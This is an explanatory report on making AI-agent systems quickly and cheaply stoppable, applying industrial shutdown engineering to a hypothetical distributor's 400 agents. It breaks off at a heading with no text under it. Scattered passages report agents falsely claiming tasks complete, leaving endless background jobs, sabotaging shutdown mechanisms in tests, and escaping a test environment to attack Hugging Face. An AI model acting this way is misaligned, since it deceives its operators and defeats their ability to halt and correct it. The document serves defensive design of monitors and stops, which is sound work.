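# Designing AI-heavy infrastructure so that it can be stopped quickly and cheaply

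## What it means to stop an AI-heavy system

An AI-heavy system is an operation in which AI models or agents do much of the work, together with the software, hardware and services they run on. A stop is any deliberate interruption of such a system, from pausing one agent to switching off a whole site. Engineers have designed stops for railways, factories and chemical plants for generations, but the subject is new for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems, and the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, includes interruptibility among the principles of its companion report on managing the risks of agents. But in *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) finds that such rules rarely settle who may stop a system, when they may do so, or what counts as a safe state, meaning a predefined condition in which the halted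 system causes no further harm.

A hypothetical distributor has 400 AI agents that order stock, set prices and dispatch deliveries. They all run on one rented model, and they use 12 outside services. Their software runs in three cloud accounts. One night the pricing agents cut every price by 90%. An instruction to "turn off the AI" could then mean a dozen different things, some of which would leave the wrong prices in place.

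### Models, agents and tools

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as text into an output. Training is the costly process of adjusting those numbers using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody uses it. Halting the training of a future model does not affect copies already running, so an operator responding to a problem usually needs to stop inference or something that depends on it.

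A language model on its own only assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) and has no side effects. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists four additions that turned such models into agents: a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model, a fixed interface to outside tools, files and notes that survive the session, and extras such as schedules and background tasks. An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it take actions over many steps with little human involvement. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes tools as the means by which an agent causes effects. Examples include a web browser, a payment service and a command line. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that allow the program to use these tools.

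It helps to distinguish the model, the program that calls it and the credentials the program uses. When a pricing agent at the distributor lowers a price, the program first sends the model some sales figures and a list of available tools. The model returns text requesting a new price. The program reads the request, uses its credential to change the price in the web shop, then reports the result to the model and asks for the next step. Perez makes the same point about email, noting that a model asked to send one only outputs a request. Because the program is ordinary software, ordinary measures work on it. If someone revokes the credential, closes the account or cuts the connection, the action fails whatever text the model produces.

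### What outlasts an agent

The new price is now stored in the web shop's database, so switching the agent off will not remove it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes several kinds of persistence that people tend to lump together, two of which are important when stopping a system. "Environmental persistence" refers to changes that remain in the world when the agent is no longer observing them. "Authority persistence" refers to credentials or permissions that outlast the interaction they were granted for. An operator who halts an agent without revoking its credentials leaves those credentials usable.

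Agents also leave running programs behind. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, file storage and command-line access. One researcher asked an agent to write the time into a file and watch whether the file went stale. The agent started two background scripts, neither with any condition for ending, and reported that the setup was complete. In another trial, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, and one of them created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. These trials show that a short request can leave programs running on a server indefinitely, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers were deliberately trying to provoke loops.

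A stop command can appear to succeed without stopping everything. When Li and colleagues tested the command for stopping a task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it reported success and deleted the task from its list in all five runs, but the underlying process kept running. The design of *Richard* (2026), a voice assistant that performs background tasks for its user, states explicitly that ending the conversation does not cancel the tasks, and that cancelling a task does not undo what it has already written to an outside service.

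For these reasons, Sharma and Shah treat shutting down an agent as a procedure with several parts. The operator has to cancel requests still on their way to a tool, revoke any access the agent holds on someone's behalf, close its sessions and keep a final record. For requests that can no longer be cancelled, they want a compensating action, or at least a plan for one. For example, if a dispatch agent has already sent 300 delivery orders to a haulier, the vans will leave in the morning unless somebody cancels the orders with the haulier.

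### Pause, shutdown and withdrawal

A pause keeps the system's state so that work can resume from the same place. A shutdown ends the running programs and loses anything they had not saved, so restarting may mean repeating work and checking what was half done. In a product withdrawal, a supplier takes a model or service away from its users, whatever they are doing with it.

Designers of agent software increasingly build these as separate controls. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, has distinct operations for pausing, resuming, revoking and terminating an agent. Revocation must block new work and specify what happens to work already in progress. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), makes similar distinctions. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end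 user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. It would also have regulators consider milder measures, such as slowing a model and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on July 23, 2026, and was still in committee in mid-September.

The clearest recent withdrawal came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer and keep its other models available. Nothing was destroyed, and the company restored access in stages, with Fable 5 back in service worldwide on July 1.

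When a provider withdraws a model, the systems that depend on it shut down too, usually in an untidy way. If the distributor had rented Fable 5, it would have lost all 400 agents at once through a stop that it did not order and could not refuse. Its credentials would still have worked, its scheduled jobs would still have started, and its half-finished orders would have been left incomplete.

### Latency, complexity and cost

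Three quantities describe how good a stop is. Stop latency is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the confirmed end of harmful effects. Stop complexity is the number of actions, people, permissions and ordering rules the stop requires. Stop cost is the loss and expense that the stop itself causes, such as lost work, lost service, repair and restart.

The bad night at the distributor, with invented figures, illustrates latency, complexity and cost. The first absurd price appears at 1:40, and an alert wakes an engineer at 2:00. She holds the dispatch agents first, because otherwise vans will leave with the underpriced goods, and then pauses the pricing agents in two of the cloud accounts. She has no access to the third. At 2:55 she reaches a colleague who does, and the colleague pauses the remaining agents. At 3:10 the engineer restores the old prices and checks them. The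 latency is 90 minutes, although each pause took a few seconds. The complexity comes to five actions, two people, permissions in three accounts and one ordering rule. The cost includes the genuine orders that the company could not process during the halt and the morning that staff spend restarting the agents. It excludes the losses on goods sold at a tenth of their price, which are damage from the fault and would have been smaller with a faster stop.

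The three quantities trade off against one another. Cutting off the rented model would have halted all 400 agents within moments with a single action, but it would have cost much more and left the wrong prices on the site.

The engineer could change almost none of this at 1:40. The company had long ago spread its agents over three accounts with no common control, which fixed the number of pauses. It had given the engineer access to only two of the accounts, so he needed a second person, and waiting for that person took up a good part of the latency. Much of the cost depended on whether the agents had been saving their progress as they ran. An operator's speed and judgment still matter in an emergency, but even noticing the problem depends on alarms that someone set up earlier.

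The June withdrawal shows the same thing at full scale. A narrower stop would have satisfied the order, but according to Perez, Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can surely cut it off easily. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". The distributor could not cut off the model itself because other firms own the machines, and a cutoff would not have corrected any prices. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall also interviewed, describes a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" and thinks it is hopeless unless companies decide beforehand how they will respond.

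### Four kinds of stop

Most of these difficulties also arise in older technologies, though seldom all together. Perez sorts stops into four kinds, typified by the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI. The four kinds can't simply be ranked by difficulty, because a plant and a railway are hard to stop in different ways, and a real system can combine features of several kinds.

**The escalator.** The danger is visible to anyone nearby, pressing the stop button takes no expertise or permission, and stopping the machine usually makes people safer. The hard part is getting someone to press the button. In February 2026 a rider fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The rider died ten days later. The transit authority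 then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little about the campaign, but the difference between them was how soon someone pressed the button. Even an escalator isn't always safe to stop, because an emergency stop is abrupt enough to throw riders, so misuse is also a concern. Washington's transit authority once left its buttons unpublicized for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

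A chemical plant's normal operation keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, so an abrupt halt can release them and cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent. Stopping the plant therefore requires a planned sequence of steps, trained people to follow it, and automatic equipment, called safety instrumented systems, to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez compares this to the scheduled tasks and sent instructions that a halted agent leaves behind, which someone has to close in turn. The distributor's engineer faced a smaller version of this problem when she had to hold dispatch before doing anything to pricing.

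**The railway.** The hard part of stopping a train is coordination. Trains share track, so a stopped train is an obstacle to the one behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the rear guard of a stopped train to go back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. If a passenger pulls a modern alarm between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform where people can get out safely. This fails if nobody answers. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track. Stopping software also takes coordination. If the distributor pauses only its pricing agents, its ordering agents may keep buying stock to match demand created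 by the wrong prices.

Stopping an agentic AI system may have to be safe, correctly ordered, coordinated and properly authorized all at once, and control is divided. The model's developer can cut off the model, the distributor can pause its programs, and the cloud firms can shut down the machines, but none of them can stop the whole system, and effects already produced elsewhere persist. Evidence about the system's state is also unreliable, because some of it comes from the system itself. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues recorded, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explains that many goals give an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off. Some models in tests have also acted against their own shutdown. A stop should therefore not depend on the model's cooperation.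 For the distributor, that means pausing the programs and revoking their credentials from outside, rather than sending 400 agents a message asking them to stop, which would leave the decision to the model.

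## How industrial plants are brought to a stop

A hazardous chemical plant typically has two control systems, one to run it and a separate one to stop it. The basic process control system adjusts pumps and valves around the clock to keep production steady. The safety instrumented system does nothing visible for months or years. It is designed to bring the plant to its safe state, and it acts only when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance.

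### Sensor, logic and final element

In some reactors, the contents give off heat as they react, and a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. If the pump fails, the contents heat up and react faster, which heats them further, until the vessel bursts. A safety function against this has three parts. A sensor measures the temperature. A logic solver, usually a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with the trip point, the value at which the plant has to stop. A final element, such as a valve that shuts off the feed, then physically carries out the shutdown. The textbook chapter *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* describes two common kinds of final element: on/off valves that serve only the safety system, and devices that override an ordinary control valve and force it into its shutdown position. All three parts have to work, so engineers assess them together.

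The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the main standard for these systems, IEC 61511. In the first edition, replaced in 2016, IEC (2003) told designers to keep ordinary control separate from the safety system unless the ordinary controls met the same standard. If both systems share a thermometer and it sticks at a normal reading, that one fault makes the ordinary controls supply too little cooling and also stops the safety system from tripping.

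IEC also limited how much a designer could trust ordinary controls. Unless the controls met the standard, the designer had to assume they would fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about eleven years), and could not count on them to cut a risk by a factor of ten or more. The safety system needed a manual stop, such as a push button, that worked without the logic solver. Once the system stopped the plant, the plant had to stay stopped until somebody reset it.

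Designers must also choose what happens when the safety system itself loses power. Usually, electricity or compressed air holds a shutdown valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the supply fails. A cut wire therefore has the same effect as a stop command. Perez notes that this "de-energize-to-trip" design is dominant practice but not a requirement of the standard. Some equipment, such as a fire pump, can't work this way because it needs power to do its job. For such equipment, IEC required backup power and a way to detect a broken circuit. One way is to run a small current through the wire all the time, too weak to set off the device but enough to show that the wire is intact.

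Software can fail while the power is still on, so logic solvers also have a watchdog timer that the program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and a switch cuts the outputs, which sends the plant to its safe state.

### One button, several kinds of stop

Factory machines need a stop that an untrained person can use in a panic. The international standard ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop button, and iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarizes its requirements. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop function must always be available and must override the machine's other functions. It must hold until somebody deliberately resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. A person at the button must also be able to tell its span of control, meaning the section, machine or group of machines it stops.

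The stop category, not the button, determines how the machine comes to rest. Another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for robot arms. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes in a controlled way, then cuts it. Category 2 also brakes the machine in a controlled way, but leaves the power on afterwards.

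A heavy roller may keep spinning for some time after its power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. A category 1 stop can be quicker for such a machine because the motor does the braking. Category 2 is convenient for a short interruption because work can resume at once, but a machine that still has power can also move unexpectedly. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, permits categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2. A paused agent whose credentials still work is much like a machine in a category 2 stop.

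Offshore oil and gas platforms have several levels of shutdown, each stopping more than the last. Companies number the levels differently, but a typical scheme has four. A unit shutdown stops one piece of equipment, such as a compressor. A process shutdown halts production but leaves the platform's power on. An emergency shutdown, for fire or a gas leak, also closes the valves to the wells and pipelines, cuts power to equipment that could ignite gas, and often releases the gas already in the pipework to a flare. The highest level prepares the crew to abandon the platform and leaves little running beyond emergency lighting, alarms and communications. Each level triggers all the levels below it, so an operator with seconds to act has to make only one choice. These levels cover only one platform. While Piper Alpha burned in 1988, neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into shared pipelines.

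### How fast the stop has to be

The time to harm is the time between the start of a fault and unacceptable damage. Engineers in process plants call it the process safety time, which IEC 61511 defines as the period from a failure in the process or its ordinary controls to the accident that would follow if the safety function did not act.

The safety system cannot use all of that time. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee that writes the standard, worked through an example with a reactor like the one above on the Kenexis podcast in January 2025. The period starts when the pump fails, but the temperature reading takes a while to reach the trip point. The water keeps moving for a while, the temperature has to climb through its normal range, and the metal sleeve around the thermometer has to warm up. Because so many engineers mistook the whole period for the time available to their equipment,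 the committee was planning to base the requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which starts at the trip point.

Suppose the vessel would burst ten minutes after the pump failed, and the reading would reach the trip point after six minutes. The process safety time is ten minutes, but the equipment has only the last four to prevent the burst.

Many engineers want the response to take no more than half of the process safety time. According to IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026), the standards require only that the response not exceed the process safety time, and Marszal agrees that half is unnecessary. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the 50% figure a rule of thumb and "somewhat arbitrary". He also counts from the trip point, which in the example leaves four minutes, so half is two. An engineer who took half of the full ten minutes would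 accept a valve that closed five minutes after the trip, one minute after the explosion.

The margin is useful because equipment slows down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. Dearden calculates that a response taking half of the available time can slow by a compounded 7% or so a year and still be fast enough after ten years. He finds that rate "disconcertingly high" and suggests planning for it only where fouling is likely and there are no better data. For electrical parts that don't foul, he suggests 0.5% a year, which would let a new system use about 95% of the available time. A safety margin should therefore depend on how much the stop could slow before the next check.

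Each part of the chain needs its own time limit in addition to a total, because the valve's manufacturer has to know how fast the valve must close. Kenexis usually starts with ten seconds for a complete function and allots one to the sensor, one to the logic solver and eight to the valve. Sensors and logic solvers typically respond in a few tenths of a second, whereas a valve closes at roughly an inch per second. A 30-inch valve needs about half a minute, so the engineers have to confirm that the process allows that much time.

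### The probability that the stop fails

A broken safety system looks the same as a working one on standby. If a shutdown valve has rusted open, nobody finds out until it fails to close when needed or someone performs a proof test, a periodic test of whether a dormant safety function still works.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T the time between tests. The probability that the valve has failed by time t after a test is about λt, if λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs to be stopped.

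A single channel is one complete chain of sensor, logic and valve. If its failure rate λ is two per million hours and it is tested yearly, T is 8,760 hours, λT is 0.0175, and the average probability of failure is about 0.009, so the stop would fail about once in 114 demands. If the cooling pump failed once every ten years, the vessel would burst about once every 1,140 years rather than once every ten years, as it would without the stop.

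IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function cuts risk by a factor of 10 to 100, level 2 by 100 to 1,000, level 3 by 1,000 to 10,000, and level 4 by more than 10,000. A factor of 114 is just enough for level 2. If the plant had tested the function every two years, its average probability of failure on demand would have been 0.0175, and the same equipment would have reached only level 1.

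A low calculated failure probability is not enough to qualify a system for a safety level. For level 2, IEC also normally required sensors and valves to be arranged so that one dangerous failure would not prevent the stop, although a good record in earlier use could relax this requirement. The stated reason was that designers make many assumptions and the failure rates they use are uncertain.

The obvious improvement is to install a second channel and let either one stop the plant, which engineers call a one-out-of-two arrangement. If the channels fail independently, the stop fails only when both have failed, and the probability of that at time t is (λt)². This probability averages (λT)²/3 over the interval, or about 0.0001, so the second channel seems to make the stop 86 times less likely to fail.

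Real channels share causes of failure. They may come from the same factory, sit in the same corrosive vapour, or have been miscalibrated by the same technician. A standard way to account for this is to assume that a fraction β of failures disables both channels at once. With β at 5%, the shared failures contribute 0.05 × λT/2, or about 0.00044, and the independent failures contribute about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0005, five times the figure for independent channels, and shared causes account for more than four-fifths of it.

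Adding a third channel lowers the total only from 0.00053 to 0.00044, assuming that any of the three can stop the plant and that the same 5% of failures disable all of them. Once shared failures make up most of the total, a designer gains more by making the channels different, separating them or testing them more often than by adding another identical one. The IEC therefore also asked designers to look for causes of failure shared between whole layers of protection, such as a deposit that could plug both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors.

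### False stops and voting

The second channel also roughly doubles the number of false stops, because either channel can now halt the plant by mistake. A false stop, which engineers call a spurious trip, is one triggered when there was no danger. It wastes production and puts the plant through a shutdown and a restart, which carry their own hazards. It also makes staff less inclined to believe that the next stop is justified.

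Two-out-of-three voting is the usual compromise. Three channels measure the same thing, and the plant stops when any two of them signal a stop. If one channel fails silently, the other two can still stop the plant, and a false alarm from one channel is not enough to stop it. If all failures were independent, the average probability of failure on demand would be (λT)², three times that of one-out-of-two voting, because the failure of any of the three pairs of channels would disable the stop.

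The table compares the arrangements, using the same λ and yearly tests. It also assumes that each channel raises a false alarm once in ten years, that technicians repair the channel within three days, and that 5% of false alarms affect every channel at once.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand, independent channels | The same, with 5% shared failures | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
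| One channel | 0.009 | 0.009 | one in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | one in about 5 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | one in about 180 years |

Under these assumptions, voting is slightly less safe than one-out-of-two but nearly eliminates false stops. It requires the plant to buy and maintain a third channel. Shared causes limit the improvement here too, since without them voting would produce a false stop only about once in 2,000 years.

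IEC required the specification for every safety system to give a maximum allowable rate of false stops. To reduce false stops, Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, proposes delaying a trip where analysis of the process safety time shows there is time to spare, especially in plants that take a long time to shut down and start up. The delay lets a brief disturbance pass, but it also uses up time that the valve might need, so its safety depends on the accuracy of that analysis.

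### Triton and La Porte

The formulas assume that equipment fails by chance, but attackers can also make it fail deliberately. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a programmer at a Russian defence research institute and his co-conspirators broke into a foreign refinery between May and September 2017 and installed malware, now known as Triton, on its safety system. According to the indictment, which remains an allegation, the malware was meant to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The attackers could then have caused an accident without the safety system stopping it.

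The malware had a fault, and twice when the attackers deployed it, the safety system detected a problem and shut the refinery down. The plant was saved because a controller went to the safe state by default when its program could no longer be trusted. But a more careful attacker might have left no fault to detect.

Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis that uses the malware's other name, found that the attack relied on the ability to replace the controller's logic, which the plant's own engineers also need. It exploited no inherent flaw in the product. The controller has a keyswitch that puts it into programming mode, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded by advising plants to remove the key, lock it away and show an alarm whenever the switch was in that position. It also advised them to keep any laptop that had connected to another network off the safety network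 until it had been cleaned. Separating the safety system from ordinary control protects against faults that spread by accident, but an attacker who can reach both networks can attack each in turn.

An accidental release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, on November 15, 2014. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) traces the accident partly to maintenance the previous spring. An interlock (an automatic safeguard that blocks a dangerous condition) was supposed to close a water valve on a storage tank. To clean the tank, workers bypassed the interlock and forced the valve to stay open. Nobody removed the bypass afterwards, and the site's rules didn't require anyone to check before production resumed.

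In November, water got through the open valve and diluted a raw material, and the unit had to shut down. During the shutdown, water also entered the methyl mercaptan piping and formed an ice-like plug in the cold. The staff tried for days to clear the plug so that they could restart the unit. They warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves to relieve the pressure, not realizing that this gave the liquid methyl mercaptan a path into the waste-gas piping.

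At 2:51 a.m. on the 15th, alarms showed high pressure. The operators blamed a familiar buildup of watery condensate, and two of them went separately to the building, probably to drain the condensate. When one opened the drain valves, methyl mercaptan came out. Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors set off alarms in the control room. The operator there was still trying to bring the pressure down and did not recognize a major release. Gas alarms had sounded 32 times in the previous 17 hours, and the staff had come to associate them with the repair work. The building had no automatic siren or light. Both workers died, and so did two colleagues who ran in to help them.

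The detectors picked up the gas, but one busy person would have had to recognize the alarm and warn everyone else by voice. For Perez, La Porte shows that a stop does nothing if no signal triggers it. The CSB traces the chain of failures back to 2011 and a new incinerator whose waste-gas piping collected liquid and had no equipment to remove it safely. The bypassed interlock was a later and more ordinary failure, in which somebody had switched off a safeguard for a good reason and forgotten about it. IEC had required designers to specify how operators would clear every bypass and to put bypass switches behind a lock or password, but the bypass at La Porte was a piece of air tubing that workers had connected by hand.

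### What carries over to AI

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) presents safety instrumented systems as an established counterpart to the shutdown mechanisms that US lawmakers have proposed for AI. Much about these systems does carry over to AI, starting with the need for independence. Suppose the distributor uses an AI watcher to monitor its pricing agents and pause them when prices look absurd. If the watcher runs on the same rented model as the agents, a misunderstanding that leads an agent to cut prices may also lead the watcher to approve the cut. Nobody has measured β for such a pair. If it were 50%, a second watcher of the same kind would only halve the probability of failure in the example above, whereas fully independent channels would reduce it 86-fold. A simple program that rejects any price cut above 30% shares much less with the agents and would probably be more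 useful than a second copy of the watcher.

Designers can use industrial defaults for agents too. As with the watchdog, the distributor could issue credentials that expire after a few minutes unless a separate program renews them. If that program crashed or somebody cut its connection, the agents would lose access without anyone sending a command. As with the fire pump, the designer has to ask whether losing access is safe, since an agent halfway through placing an order might leave it incomplete.

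AI stops should be proof-tested for the same reason as valves. If revoking a permission doesn't take effect, the failure can go unnoticed until somebody tries to use the permission. Plant practice is also useful for deciding the order in which to stop things. The IEC had designers list states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several units all releasing gas to one flare. At the distributor, pausing the pricing agents is safe by itself, but pausing the staff alerts at the same time might not be.

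### What does not carry over

An engineer who knows the heat of reaction and the strength of the vessel can calculate a reactor's process safety time, the time it has before it bursts, and the answer will be the same next year. No equation gives the time between a wrong price and an unacceptable loss, because that depends on how many shoppers are awake, whether one of them posts the bargain online, and how fast the agents process orders. A software update could double the agents' speed.

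Failure rates carry over to AI systems even less well. The λ for a valve comes from long experience with many similar valves, and the formula assumes that it stays constant. Software faults come from mistakes in design or operation rather than random wear. IEC calls such failures "systematic" and has acknowledged that engineers usually cannot put a number on them. When a provider updates a rented model, the distributor's old test results may no longer apply. The same IEC standard barred artificial intelligence from level 2 logic solvers that companies wanted to approve based on past use.

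The formula also assumes that a channel is no more likely to fail when the plant needs it than at any other moment. This is reasonable for a valve, which does not resist being closed, but it may not hold for an AI model. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The situations were artificial and give no failure rate for ordinary use, but they show that a stop command can itself provoke a failure. A calculation based on λ and T leaves this out, so it has some meaning only when the model cannot reach the stop mechanism.

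Finally, a plant has a fence and drawings that show every pipe. An emergency stop button can carry a sign showing its span of control because somebody knows which machines are connected to it. The distributor's agents can start new background programs and use 12 outside services, so a sign like this could be out of date within a day. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that if an agent escapes its contained environment without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader stops at once, with different owners. To stop its agents reliably, the distributor therefore first needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where, which a chemical plant gets largely from its drawings.

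## Deciding what to stop and what state to leave it in

To decide what to switch off, the distributor needs a list of the activities its programs carry out, as well as a list of the running programs. For each activity, it writes down the worst likely harm, the time to harm, the place to stop it and the safe state to leave it in. Suppose 60 of the 400 agents set prices, 240 order stock and 100 dispatch deliveries, some of them of chilled food. The list might look like this (the figures are invented).

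| Activity | Worst likely harm | Time to harm | Where to stop it | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | The shop sells goods far below cost | 20 minutes by day, over 3 hours at night | Permission to change prices in the web shop | The site shows the last approved prices |
| Ordering | The company buys stock it cannot sell | 2 hours, when suppliers start packing | Purchasing accounts with suppliers | No new orders, and staff have completed or cancelled every half-finished one |
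| Dispatch | Unpaid or wrong goods leave the warehouse | Minutes if a van is loading, otherwise hours | Connection to the haulier | Vans on the road finish their rounds, and chilled goods are in the cold store |

For a wrong price, the company can only estimate a range for the time to harm. Suppose an average order normally brings in $150, so a 90% cut costs the company $135 per order, and the most it is willing to lose is $9,000. At 20 orders an hour, which is typical at night, it loses $2,700 an hour and reaches that limit in three hours and twenty minutes. At 200 orders an hour, in the afternoon, it reaches the limit in twenty minutes. If a shopper posts the bargain online and orders rise tenfold again, the time falls to two minutes. The engineer's 90-minute stop would have been fast enough at night but far too slow in the afternoon.

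Nobody can read an alert, find the right account and act in two minutes, so that case needs an automatic stop. Perez gives the harsher example of an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations.

Stopping one system can also change how long another takes to cause harm. If the company holds dispatch, the goods stay in the warehouse and it can still cancel underpriced orders, so the pricing fault takes longer to become expensive.

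### Six places to interrupt an agent

An agent depends on several pieces of software and equipment, and each is a possible place to stop it. Perez lists six, along with who usually controls each one.

| Stop point | Who controls it | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent's access to that tool | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
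| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The program | The model, and any copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Answers to every request | The program, with requests to tools already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Access to processors | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them rather than running them |
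| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything on that equipment | Effects elsewhere |

The model provider appears twice because it can block one customer's requests without shutting down the servers that everyone else uses. The distributor directly controls only the connections to its tools and, through its three cloud accounts, the servers that run its programs. It can also cancel its key to the rented model, which stops new instructions, but a program that has already received twenty price changes from the model will still make them.

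Cutting a single connection may not stop the orders. If the distributor closes the ordering agents' account with one supplier, the program may treat the refusal as an ordinary error and place the same order with another of the 12 outside services. The company should therefore close all the purchasing accounts together, then shut down the program so that it stops trying other ways to order. Staff should not cut the power first, because that can corrupt the logs they need to find the half-finished orders. A later section covers the problems with stops at the level of chips and buildings.

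Perez does not consider the six a complete list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed only to read. Closing that store would have been a seventh way to interrupt them as a group. The distributor should look for similar channels, such as a forecast file that the pricing agents write and the ordering agents read.

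### The cause-and-effect table

Someone who orders a stop has to work out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues pose these questions for policymakers, but the distributor's engineer faced all of them at two in the morning. Plant engineers answer most of them in advance with a cause-and-effect table, which has a row for every trigger and a column for every stop action. They usually mark the actions each trigger sets off with crosses, but numbers suit the distributor better because they also show the order of the actions.

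| Trigger | Pause that agent | Hold dispatch | Block price changes | Restore approved prices | Freeze purchasing | Revoke all other access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent repeats an action 50 times in a minute | 1 | | | | | |
| A price falls more than 30% in an hour | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Average prices drift 10% from last month's | | | 1 | | | |
| Purchases reach twice the daily norm | | | | | 1 | |
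| Deliveries outnumber paid orders | | 1 | | | | |
| The rented model stops answering | | 1 | 2 | | 3 | |
| An agent uses another agent's credentials | | 1 | 2 | | 3 | 4 |

The row for a sudden price fall repeats what the engineer did and adds a freeze on purchasing, so that the ordering agents don't respond to false demand.

The drift row covers agents that do damage through many small steps, none of which would justify a stop on its own. A trigger based on their total effect can catch this. Perez cites a monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. This is encouraging, though a fast agent may take 3.7 steps in a few seconds.

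If the model stops responding, the agents' programs keep running without it, and the model might come back at any moment and resume from information that is hours old. The table has a row for this case for both reasons.

Holding dispatch, blocking price changes and freezing purchasing each appear in four of the table's seven rows. If one of these controls is broken, the company loses its response to more than half of the dangers it has thought of, so these three should have the most reliable equipment. Every control in the table needs a named owner with access to all three cloud accounts, and a way to confirm that it worked, such as trying a harmless price change and checking that the web shop rejects it.

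### From one agent to the whole firm

A table can't cover every fault. For the faults it leaves out, the distributor needs a few predefined stops of increasing size, like the shutdown levels on an offshore platform.

Level 1 pauses one agent and revokes its credentials. Level 2 stops one activity, for example all 60 pricing agents in all three cloud accounts, and leaves the goods on sale at the last approved prices. Level 3 stops all 400 agents by revoking their access to the 12 outside services and then shutting down their programs. The web shop stays open, and warehouse staff release urgent deliveries by hand. Level 4 stops the firm's trading. The shop takes no orders and the staff send nothing out, because nobody yet knows which records are correct. Even then, the alarms, logs, telephones and cold store stay on. Each level includes the ones below it, so an engineer can move up a level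 without first finding out which agents are at fault.

Broader stops generally need fewer actions but interrupt more unaffected work. Suppose it takes two minutes to identify and pause one faulty agent. In the afternoon, with twenty minutes before the loss becomes unacceptable, the engineer could pause ten agents one by one. If a bad software update had affected 30, she would need an hour. A level 2 stop takes only three pauses, one per account, but it also halts the 30 pricing agents that the update didn't affect.

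That trade-off is worthwhile for pricing, since a shop can run on yesterday's prices for a day or so. It is much worse for dispatch, where a level 2 stop halts every delivery. The company should therefore be quicker to stop all the pricing agents than all the dispatch agents. There are more dispatch agents, but the number of agents a stop reaches is a poor guide to how much disruption it causes.

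The choice of stop point doesn't determine how broad a stop is either. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network operator can block one address or many, and that a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The breadth depends on whether someone has built a way to make the narrower stop.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

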